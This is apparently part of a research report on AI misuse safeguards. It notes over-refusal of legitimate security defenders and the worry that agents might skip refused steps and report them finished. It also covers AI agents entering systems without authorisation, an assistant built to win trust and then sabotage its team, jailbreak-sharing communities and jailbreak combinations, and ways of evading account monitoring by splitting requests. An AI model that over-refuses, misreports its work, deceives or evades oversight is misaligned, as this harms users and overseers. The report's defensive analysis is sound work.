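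The campaign attracted very little attention. The videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most-viewed meme on one art site had 108. Account removals explain this more directly than the refusal does, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Even with a good plan from ChatGPT, the operation would probably have struggled because it had no real audience. In a separate Russian-linked case in the same report, one prompt produced a batch of seven tweets. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827.

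The delay was also short, since at most about two weeks passed between the refusal and the first signs of the campaign. OpenAI doesn't know whether the operators had meant to start sooner.

The refusal may have been more useful to investigators. It left OpenAI with a detailed plan to compare with later events, and because the user came back, OpenAI also received the report that led it to the posts. OpenAI eventually banned the account, but if it had done so immediately after the refusal, it would probably have lost that lead. OpenAI doesn't say whether the refusal itself drew its attention to the user. In the chikungunya case, by contrast, the blocked request prompted the investigation that uncovered the whole platform.

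Refusals can also give useful information to the people they are meant to stop. The developer of that platform knew which biology questions Claude would reject and tested the software to make sure it sent those questions elsewhere.

### Open-weight models as the next-best route

For many users, the next-best option is an open-weight model, which runs outside the provider's filters and monitoring. It may still have refusal training, but anyone with the parameters can often reverse it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some of these models rarely refuse even without this change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received.

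Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap seems wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

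These estimates depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so they don't show how either kind of model would do against a company that actively defends its network.

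Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months on average, but how long a refusal delays a user depends on the task. Open-weight models can already write polite letters, translate propaganda and produce simple malware, so refusing such requests mostly just inconveniences the user. For tasks that only the newest closed models can do, the gap gives defenders some time to prepare, though it can be short. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

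The price of using these models is not much of a deterrent. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

Talos observed a Spanish speaker who wanted to break into small apps on the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept objecting, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The first model's refusals did little more than delay him. In at least one app, his agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users and prepared to withdraw money.

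Other users went to considerable trouble to stay with closed models. The bird flu researcher kept using weak versions of Claude for weeks, and a Chinese military researcher kept using Claude while also running a private model. These people apparently thought the substitutes were worse, at least for part of their work. If they were right, refusing them had some value. But Anthropic can only observe the people who stayed or came back, so it can't tell from its cases how many left for good.

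### When safeguards block the defenders

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company urgently needed AI help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its team wanted to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, which required giving a model large amounts of real attack code. The team first tried commercial models (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable), but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

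The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days. The same lack of refusals that worried SaferAI made the model useful here. Running it locally also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company.

Hugging Face calls this an "asymmetry problem", because the safeguards stopped its investigators while no usage policy bound the attacker. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an emergency, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

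When Hugging Face published this account, it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later identified the main one as an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how easily criminals avoid filters, but it is strong evidence that those same filters can block a genuine defender in an emergency. Trusted access could have helped the investigators if they had obtained it before the attack.

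The competition data from Campbell and colleagues suggest that the problem extends beyond one incident. Every request came from a student defending a system, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The researchers counted vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. The refusal rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for strengthening a system against attack, but zero for reading ordinary logs. The models are old and newer ones may do better, but Hugging Face had the same difficulty two years later.

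Campbell and colleagues also worry about how refusals affect automated defenders. A person can rephrase a refused request or do the task by hand, while an agent might skip the step and report that it had finished. They did not test whether this happens, and a well-designed agent could ask a person for help instead.

### How a filter with few false alarms can block mostly honest users

Attackers are rare among a popular model's users, which makes even a small false-alarm rate important. Suppose a million people each send one request in a week, and one in 10,000 is an attacker. That makes 100 attackers and 999,900 honest users. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of the attackers. The share of blocked people who are attackers is then

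d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of attackers (0.0001), d is the proportion of them the filter catches (0.95), and f is its false-alarm rate among honest users. The table gives the results for three values of f. The first two borrow the rates from Anthropic's old and new filters for illustration.

| False-alarm rate | Attackers blocked | Honest users blocked | Attackers as a share of those blocked |
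|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 95 | about 50 | 66% |

Even if the filter wrongly blocks only 0.05% of honest users, it blocks five of them for every attacker. To block more attackers than honest users, it would need to make fewer than one mistake per 10,500 honest users. Raising the threshold would reduce mistakes, but it would normally let more attackers through as well, so achieving the rate in the last row of the table requires a better filter, not just a different setting.

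If each honest user sent 50 requests and the filter's mistakes were independent, about 2.5% of honest users, or nearly 25,000 people, would be wrongly blocked at least once. In practice mistakes cluster, because someone who works on a sensitive subject will trigger the filter repeatedly while most people never do.

This clustering can hide serious failures. Suppose 200 of the million users are investigating break-ins, and the filter blocks half of them on top of the 500 honest users it already blocked. The overall false-alarm rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.06%. A provider that tracked only the overall rate would hardly notice that it had blocked 100 of the people who most needed help. To catch such failures, it would have to measure mistakes separately for groups such as security staff and virologists.

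Blocking five honest users to stop one attacker may be justified if the attacker wants a biological weapon and the honest users lose a few minutes. The same ratio is much harder to justify for a filter against phishing emails, which people can write without AI. Blocking 95 attackers also prevents fewer than 95 attacks, because some will find another model. Honest users can switch models too, as Hugging Face did, but if a company has to look for one during a break-in, the intruder has more time inside its network.

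## Communities that share jailbreaks

Someone who wants to get past a refusal or a filter can use methods that other people have found. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting jailbreaks as screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, and groups soon formed to collect and improve them. Most members of these groups are probably not criminals, but a criminal can copy what they post.

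### From discovery to patch

Someone finds an input that gets a model to give an answer it normally refuses to give, and posts it. Other people try it, report whether it works and adapt it to other models. Copies spread to more sites. Eventually the provider notices and changes the model or adds a filter. The input then stops working for most people, and users start looking for a new one.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced this cycle through its first year. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, prompt-collecting websites, open datasets and Discord, a chat service whose groups often require an invitation. Of these prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which the researchers grouped by similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members, and on average two accounts shared each of these over 42 days. The larger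 families circulated for an average of 208 days, through 24 accounts and seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied the jailbreaks that worked and let the rest disappear. However, people can keep sharing a jailbreak after it stops working, so these figures don't show how long each one worked.

New families of jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached other websites about 23 days later. One family took more than 100 days to spread beyond Discord, apparently because members had asked each other not to post it publicly. Fewer people can use a jailbreak that stays private, but the provider may take longer to notice it.

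OpenAI's November 2023 update of GPT-3.5 made well-known jailbreaks much less effective. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from the 11 largest families on questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and the average success rate fell from 67% on the June version to 10% on the new one. That was worse than asking the same questions directly, which would have got answers 42% of the time because the list included topics on which the model was lenient, such as legal and financial advice. The new version also refused to add one and one if the sum came with a known jailbreak, which suggests that it was reacting to the jailbreak's text rather than to the request.

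Small changes of wording can easily get round a defence of that kind. They raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks from 48% to as much as 86%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that newer models still had the same weakness. The researchers expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because providers patch them, so they built new versions from the underlying methods. Even if a patch makes a particular text useless, the community still knows the idea behind it.

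### Who takes part, and why

Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of them had done so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days. Together, the 28 long-term accounts contributed only around 250 jailbreaks, or at most 18% of the collection, while the one-time posters may have contributed as much as 45%.

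Post counts don't show who came up with the ideas, because someone who changes a few words of another person's jailbreak counts as much as its inventor. They are also a poor guide to influence, at least in a related community. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied people who share ways of making sexual images of others without their consent. On Reddit, the ten accounts whose referral links drew the most replies averaged about three posts and 145 replies each, while the ten most frequent posters averaged 34 posts and 21 replies.

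Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who attacked AI models, starting with those most active in public discussions. The interviews took place between December 2022 and January 2023. The participants included researchers, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Many also worried about the technology and wanted to show that companies had less control over it than they claimed. Some liked the attention (one person's joke was seen by 100,000 people), and others hoped to be hired or already did this work professionally.

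None of the 28 interviewees admitted to wanting to do harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to tell them about crimes, and they chose to study people who shared their work openly. The interviews are good evidence about the visible community but little evidence about people who only read the posts or who trade jailbreaks privately.

People outside these communities also commonly try to get around refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. Of the 351 who remembered a refusal, 231 had tried to get the answer anyway. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons. Some people thought the refusal was wrong, including one who was writing a book with a gory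 scene and another who was sure the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The survey suggests that unnecessary refusals give people with no harmful purpose a reason to look for workarounds. Its broad definition of jailbreaking includes ordinary arguing with a chatbot, so the 231 people who tried, about a quarter of respondents, do not necessarily belong to a jailbreak community and would not necessarily join one.

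### A crowd with a shared memory

A safeguard test usually measures what a limited group of people can do in a limited time, while a community that shares jailbreaks has many more people, no deadline, and access to what earlier members learned. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of researchers who work on attacks against models, reports that most such research still uses single messages, although the interviewees thought tests should include longer and more social exchanges.

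Suppose a filter is so good that one person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past it in an afternoon. If 20 testers each spend an afternoon on it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 2%

If each of 2,000 people has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. In practice, members often try similar things, which lowers the chance, but they also build on each other's near misses, which raises it. Publication matters as much as the number of people. Without it, about two people would succeed and only they would benefit. Once someone posts a jailbreak, everyone who reads the post can use it until the provider reacts.

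One jailbreak forum on Reddit had over 229,000 members before it closed. If one in 100 of them had spent 45 minutes attacking Anthropic's latest weapons filter, they would have matched the 1,700 hours its testers put in. A hobbyist's hour is probably worth less than an expert tester's, but hobbyists are unpaid and can start again after each patch.

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no system for recording what they had tried, and much of the community's shared knowledge existed as screenshots scattered across several sites. Timm and colleagues organised this kind of knowledge by collecting 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code collections, forums and chat servers, and then combined them. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, meaning that they worked on more than 75% of the test questions in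 at least one dangerous field. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks, so knowing which ideas tend to work greatly raised the success rate.

That knowledge was much less useful against better-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and at least $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which withstood every attack. The study left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, so a persistent person might succeed where these fixed combinations failed.

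In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) dispute the idea of an escalating contest between attackers and providers. They compared features such as length, vocabulary and predictability across more than two million conversations, including some from hacking events. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and users' messages did not become more complex over time. The models produced less toxic text after updates. Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity has a practical limit and that defenders can catch up, unless academic researchers publish more sophisticated attacks for others to copy.

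Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. They counted an attempt whenever the user's text scored as toxic, and a success when the model's text did too. This definition could count an exchange of crude jokes as a successful jailbreak but would exclude a polite lie about having permission to attack a server. Shen and colleagues studied jailbreaks that people had chosen to share, and found that they were 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and tended to get longer when OpenAI updated its models. Even a short jailbreak in simple language, which anyone can paste, might take a crowd months to discover.

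### Closing a forum

Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit gave no warning. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that Reddit cited its rule against breaking the site.

The same article describes harm on the forum itself. A member posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and someone replied with a fake image. Reddit removed both after WIRED asked about them. The requester didn't need to learn a jailbreak because another member made the image. The hybrid actor was two people and a model, and the provider might have seen only one of the people.

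PiunikaWeb found that members were moving to Discord within hours of the ban. X, which hosts many of the same discussions and offers Grok, changed its terms from 15 January 2026 to forbid jailbreaking, and may close the accounts of users who break the rule. These measures make casual users less likely to come across jailbreaks. But providers and researchers lose a place to watch for new ones, and the Discord family that stayed private for months suggests that the measures might help some jailbreaks last longer. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

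### Subscriptions for people who don't want to search

Some sellers turn jailbreaks into a product. Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, appears in Google's search results and has a public price list with five tiers. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the security firm ThreatDown traced it to jailbroken access to Grok. Sellers of stolen keys mainly offer access, but a service like this also gets past the safeguards for its customers, who don't need to follow the forums or keep track of patches. The business still depends on the AI provider, which can patch the jailbreak or close the accounts.

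Other sellers avoid that risk by using a model without safeguards. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such service, Luciferus, which the security company Sophos found on the Exploit forum in August. The advertisement offered three subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the seller's website charged $22 to $47. The seller claimed to have built the model, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Sophos asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to control someone else's computer and received source code, but did not run it.

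A provider's patch can't affect a service like Luciferus, but the service's customers may be paying for a model they could download for free. The advertisement shows that someone thought the service would sell, but it is poor evidence that many people bought it or used it in a crime.

### Patches, bounties and jobs

Providers have reason to learn about jailbreaks early, and the public community has helped them do so from the start. Inie and colleagues report that a few very active people kept public collections of jailbreaks, which model developers consulted when their companies urgently needed testers. Professional testers also used ideas from Twitter to build their own tools. Hiring community members gives a provider their experience and gives them a legitimate way to be paid for it, which at least one interviewee openly wanted.

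Bug bounties can reach people who want money but not a job. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its first filter for weapons questions, and paid $55,000 in total to the four people who got through all eight levels. Such a programme involves some members of these communities, so it tests safeguards under more realistic conditions than a small team can. It also encourages people who find jailbreaks to tell the provider before telling everyone else.

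However, money satisfies only some of the motives that Inie and colleagues found. People who want recognition or want to warn the public that a safeguard doesn't work may prefer to publish, which they can't do if a bounty requires secrecy. A criminal who already earns money from a jailbreak would also need a good reason to give it up.

Outside these programmes, reporting a jailbreak can be difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff find such flaws, so he has an interest in better treatment for people who report them. The concern is still reasonable, because if a company's terms allow it to close accounts for jailbreaking, a person who reports a jailbreak risks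 losing their account when they could have stayed quiet and kept using the method.

A quick patch isn't enough if it only recognises one text. Timm and colleagues recommend independent checks on the request, the model's reasoning and the answer, so that a jailbreak that defeats one check may still fail against another.

### How much criminals rely on shared jailbreaks

Most of the attackers in Talos's recovered logs did not need these communities' help, because claiming to have permission was enough. This is strong evidence that much of today's AI-assisted hacking does not require shared jailbreaks.

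Research on criminals' own forums also suggests a modest role. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. They found that people had overstated how important jailbroken models were for teaching hacking. Beginners valued the company and identity they got from a hacking community as much as the knowledge, and those with little skill got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI-written code. Criminals mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and had most success with them in work that was already highly automated, such as running fake accounts and some romance scams.

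Hughes and colleagues were also more positive about safeguards than Talos, finding encouraging signs that they limit the spread of new harms. Forum posts can include people who tried AI, failed and complained, who are mostly missing from Talos's logs. But the posts probably miss skilled users who have no reason to discuss what works. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* appeared in March 2026, several months before Google found the exploit_agent system, so its finding of little technical disruption may already be out of date for the most capable groups.

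Shared jailbreaks are likely to matter most when people can no longer get past a safeguard with a false explanation, but the safeguard still has gaps that a crowd can find. Most jailbreaks shared on the forums probably fail for weapons questions on the best-defended models. If providers get better at rejecting unsupported claims of permission, more criminals may need these communities, although some will switch to an open-weight model.

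## Monitoring accounts and agents

A user may get past one refusal with a jailbreak or a false explanation, but the provider can still monitor the account's activity over time and the actions of the user's agents. Monitoring lets the provider assess more of a course of action than filters or refusals do, but only the part that passes through its own service.

### What providers keep

Providers need stored records to compare requests over time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs on API customers for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

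Even for business customers with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It could know that a classifier had flagged an account nine times in a week without having the conversations. That may be enough to notice someone who repeatedly breaks a known rule. But if investigators later learned of a new kind of fraud, they couldn't search the old conversations for it.

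In June 2026 Anthropic began to require that all users' conversations with its strongest models be kept for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one type of jailbreak, for instance, the user keeps rewording the same request, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

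### From conversations to an investigation

Staff can't read all of a popular model's conversations, so software has to select the accounts they look at. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, early 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a version of Claude that could operate a computer. In the paper's example of the problem, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

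A model first summarises each exchange, including the user's apparent intent and anything that happened in the real world. The summary is a few hundred tokens long, even if the exchange ran to hundreds of thousands. A model then writes a report on the overall pattern across hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and cites typical exchanges. It also assigns the report a harm tier, which helps decide whether a person reviews it. If the report seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

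Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough for a reader to decide whether there was harm. At that rate, a report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 that were not accurate enough, so reviewers need to see some of the original text. The monitoring system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed them. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was advertisement spam on online marketplaces.

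A summary of any one of the rental fraudster's exchanges would describe a landlord answering enquiries. A report on the whole month might mention 40 deposit receipts for one two-bedroom flat, which would be hard to explain innocently. If he stopped after one victim, his account would look like any other landlord's.

Other methods compare many accounts at once. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations from many users by topic, which can reveal coordination that isn't visible in any single conversation. The tool uncovered a network of automated accounts abusing the free version of Claude.

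Human investigators also use evidence from outside the conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions unusual spikes in activity, industry reports and posts on hacker forums. In the case of the French advertising agency, Anthropic connected about 70 of the supposedly independent news sites to one operator's account because the sites shared hosting. Some influence operations reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Repeated text could help link accounts, since two strangers are unlikely to write the same long document. Operators try to prevent such links by rotating accounts and by using foreign phone numbers and services that hide their location.

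### Why linking requests matters

A simplified example shows how much a provider can gain by linking activity. Suppose that about 1 in 10,000 accounts is malicious, and that malicious accounts are 1.5 times as likely as honest ones to send a certain kind of request. Each such request then multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 1.5:

odds after n requests = (1 / 10,000) × 1.5^n

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

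| Requests seen together | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 95% |

If one account sends 20 of these requests, the probability is about 25%. If the same person spreads them evenly over four accounts, each account has five requests and a probability below 0.1%, so none would attract attention unless the provider knew that the requests belonged together.

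A 25% probability that an account is being misused justifies a closer look but not a ban. If investigators read the conversations in every account at that level, about three out of four of the users would be innocent.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. Among honest accounts, someone who has sent one such request must be no more likely than anyone else to send another, and the same must be true among malicious accounts. But real requests often come in runs. A company's security tester, for example, may send all 20 for a single innocent reason. If those 20 requests contained only as much information as eight independent ones, the probability would be about 0.3%. A system that ignored this dependence would be far too suspicious of security testers, virologists and other specialists.

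Harmless requests lower the odds. If the person added 20 of them, each multiplying the odds by 0.9, the probability would fall from 25% to about 4%. Spreading the 20 suspicious requests evenly over 80 days would also lower the probability, to about 0.2%, because a 30-day log would contain only seven or eight of them at any time.

Wrongly linking requests can make honest people look malicious. If a reseller passed on five requests from each of four honest customers through one account, that account would seem 25% likely to be malicious. Similarly, a thief who uses a stolen key raises suspicion of its owner. Before a provider adds up the evidence, it needs some reason to think that one person or group sent all the requests.

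### A risk score that adds

A provider with thousands of suspicious accounts also has to decide which to investigate first. Guru and colleagues rated 832 banned accounts using the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which adds scores for the actor, the model's contribution and the impact instead of multiplying them.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplying them makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing an essential part will fail. But a provider often has no information about one of the factors. Guru and colleagues give the example of someone who openly intends harm and builds working malware with Claude, although nobody has found a victim. If the provider entered zero for impact, the whole score would be zero.

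The table uses invented scores from 0 to 1 for each factor. The last two columns convert the product and the average to a scale of 100. (An average is a sum with equal weights.)

| Account | Actor | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a known victim | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51 | 80 |
| Malware developer, no victim found | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
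| Authorised security tester | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 |
| Beginner with a crude tool | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

Multiplication misses the malware developer entirely. Addition flags him but gives the honest tester the same score. If the provider had ten such developers and 200 such testers among its customers, and reviewed every account scoring above 50, its staff would open 210 accounts to find the ten developers. That may be reasonable when a missed case could lead to a major attack, but 200 of those reviews would be false alarms that intrude on legitimate work.

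Much of the problem comes from using zero to mean "unknown". If the provider entered 0.5 for the developer's unknown impact, multiplication would give him a score of 41, while the tester would stay at zero. Multiplication would still miss an inexperienced user with no bad intentions who accidentally makes a dangerous exploit with a coding agent. Guru and colleagues want to find that user because the model's help reveals a gap in its safeguards. Addition is therefore better suited to finding cases that deserve attention than to deciding whom to punish.

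### When a ban is not enough

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers decided that its owner had broken the usage policy. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police say the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada, in February 2026.

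O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI then required before it contacted the police. OpenAI also has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed this person's second account, which the company found only after the person's name became public.

O'Leary does not say that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, so this may not be a case of a hybrid actor. But it shows that a person can keep the most important parts of a plan out of the conversation, a problem that also applies to hybrid actors. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible to account for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account banned in June 2025 to the police.

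More flexible criteria should catch more dangerous people, but they will probably also lead OpenAI to report more innocent people to the police. For someone who was only venting anger or writing a violent story, a police visit is much worse than a refused request. O'Leary acknowledges the conflict with privacy but doesn't say how many more users OpenAI expects to report.

### What companies tell each other

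Providers can partly make up for their limited view by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement, announced in March 2025, under which AI companies exchange jailbreaks, details of possible threat actors and technical signs of attacks. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that three of these members were also using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who copied their models' answers on a large scale.

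The agreement defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them. The rental fraudster pays for his account and asks polite questions, so he would not clearly count as a threat.

A company must also suspect a user before it has anything to share. If someone split 20 mildly suspicious requests equally among four companies, each would estimate the risk at 0.08% and none would report it. Meserole, who directs the Forum, wants such channels to focus on meaningful signals instead of volume. This keeps them manageable but leaves out weak evidence that matters only in combination. Sharing should work best against people at least one company has already caught.

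Companies also worry about the legal risks of sharing, and Meserole asks for clear guidance on which security information competitors may exchange under antitrust and export-control rules. The Forum plans to try sharing information with AI developers outside its membership, which could leave banned users fewer places to start again unnoticed.

### What an agent monitor looks for

An agent usually leaves a more detailed record than a chatbot. The scaffolding can log each command or tool call with its exact inputs and result, and may also log the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. A monitor, which can be a set of rules or another model, checks this record during the work or afterwards and can raise an alarm, pause the agent or block an action.

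What a monitor detects depends on what it is designed to check. Many monitors check whether the agent is still doing what its user wants. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic added real-time monitoring after Claude agents entered real computer systems during tests. Nobody at Anthropic had wanted the agents to do this, so checking their actions against people's wishes could have revealed the break-ins.

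The same comparison gives the wrong answer when the user wants the harm, as this table shows.

| | The agent follows the user's wishes | The agent departs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user | Normal work, no alarm | Alarm, correctly |
| Malicious user | Harm, no alarm | Alarm, even if the agent has refused to continue the crime |

If a fraudster's agent stopped sending false receipts to students, a monitor that only compared the agent's actions with the fraudster's wishes would treat the refusal as the fault.

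A monitor for hybrid actors must also check whether an action would harm someone else or break a rule that no user can waive. This is harder because the answer often depends on facts outside the record, such as who owns a server. An agent's record may still contain evidence of some of these facts. If a user claims to own a server and the first command returns another company's name, the monitor can detect the contradiction. Chat logs contain fewer such clues because the person acts elsewhere and doesn't have to report the results.

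Guru and colleagues are developing signals that don't depend on what the user wants. These include long chains of actions without a person's involvement, decisions by the model to move to a new part of a network, and attack tools connected to the model. They would have been well suited to detecting the GTG-1002 campaign. But authorised security testers work in similar ways, so the signals need to be combined with a check for permission.

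Limits on tools, like comparisons with the user's wishes, are weaker when the user is malicious. Meserole recommends that, for riskier uses, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. This makes it harder for an outsider to trick an honest user's agent into leaking data, but it does much less against a malicious user, who can move the data between agents by hand.

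### Approval by the wrongdoer

The approval prompts built into many agents protect an honest user from the agent's mistakes and from outsiders who tamper with its instructions. They work only if the person approving the action would object to harm.

*Secure human oversight of AI* lists four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must understand the system and the consequences of intervening, have the power to change what it does, be in control of their own actions, and have fitting intentions. A fraudster who supervises his own agent may meet the first three conditions better than most users. He knows the scheme, can stop the agent at any time, and pays close attention because his money depends on it. He lacks only fitting intentions, so meeting the other three conditions makes the fraud work better.

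More detailed prompts or longer pauses can reduce careless approval, but they won't stop a user who intends harm. In that case, approval has to come from someone who doesn't share the user's aim. A company can require a second employee to approve payments, for example, although that fails if the whole company is involved. A person who uses an agent at home usually has no second approver, so only the provider or an outside service such as a bank can object.

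### An experiment with a malicious team member

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, March 2026) tested whether language models could spot malicious behaviour in the records of a human-AI team. The records came from 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, that played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant was helpful for the first ten rounds to gain the players' trust, then tried to make the team fail. The monitoring models received the chat, the players' and assistant's choices, and data on how much the players trusted each teammate, but not the trivia questions or possible answers.

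When the monitors received ten rounds at a time, OpenAI's o3 did best and was right 82% of the time, followed by GPT-4.1 at 81%. GPT-4o scored 51%, about the same as guessing, because half of the samples were malicious. o3 did just as well with five rounds. With a single round, every model without extra training judged every sample harmless. Musaffar and colleagues call this tendency "benign bias", and it was generally stronger in smaller models and with shorter records.

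The researchers then trained one small model on 50 single rounds. It caught every malicious round but flagged about 18% of the helpful ones. To reduce false alarms, they classed an assistant as malicious only after several flagged rounds. A threshold of three worked best, with about 78% accuracy.

This is good evidence that a longer record helps, but acting on a fixed number of flags would cause many false alarms in long, honest sessions. If each helpful round had an independent 18% chance of a false flag, an assistant that helped throughout all 25 rounds would have about an 85% chance of collecting at least three. If only 1 in 10,000 accounts were malicious, the same 18% rate would produce about 1,800 false alarms for each malicious account.

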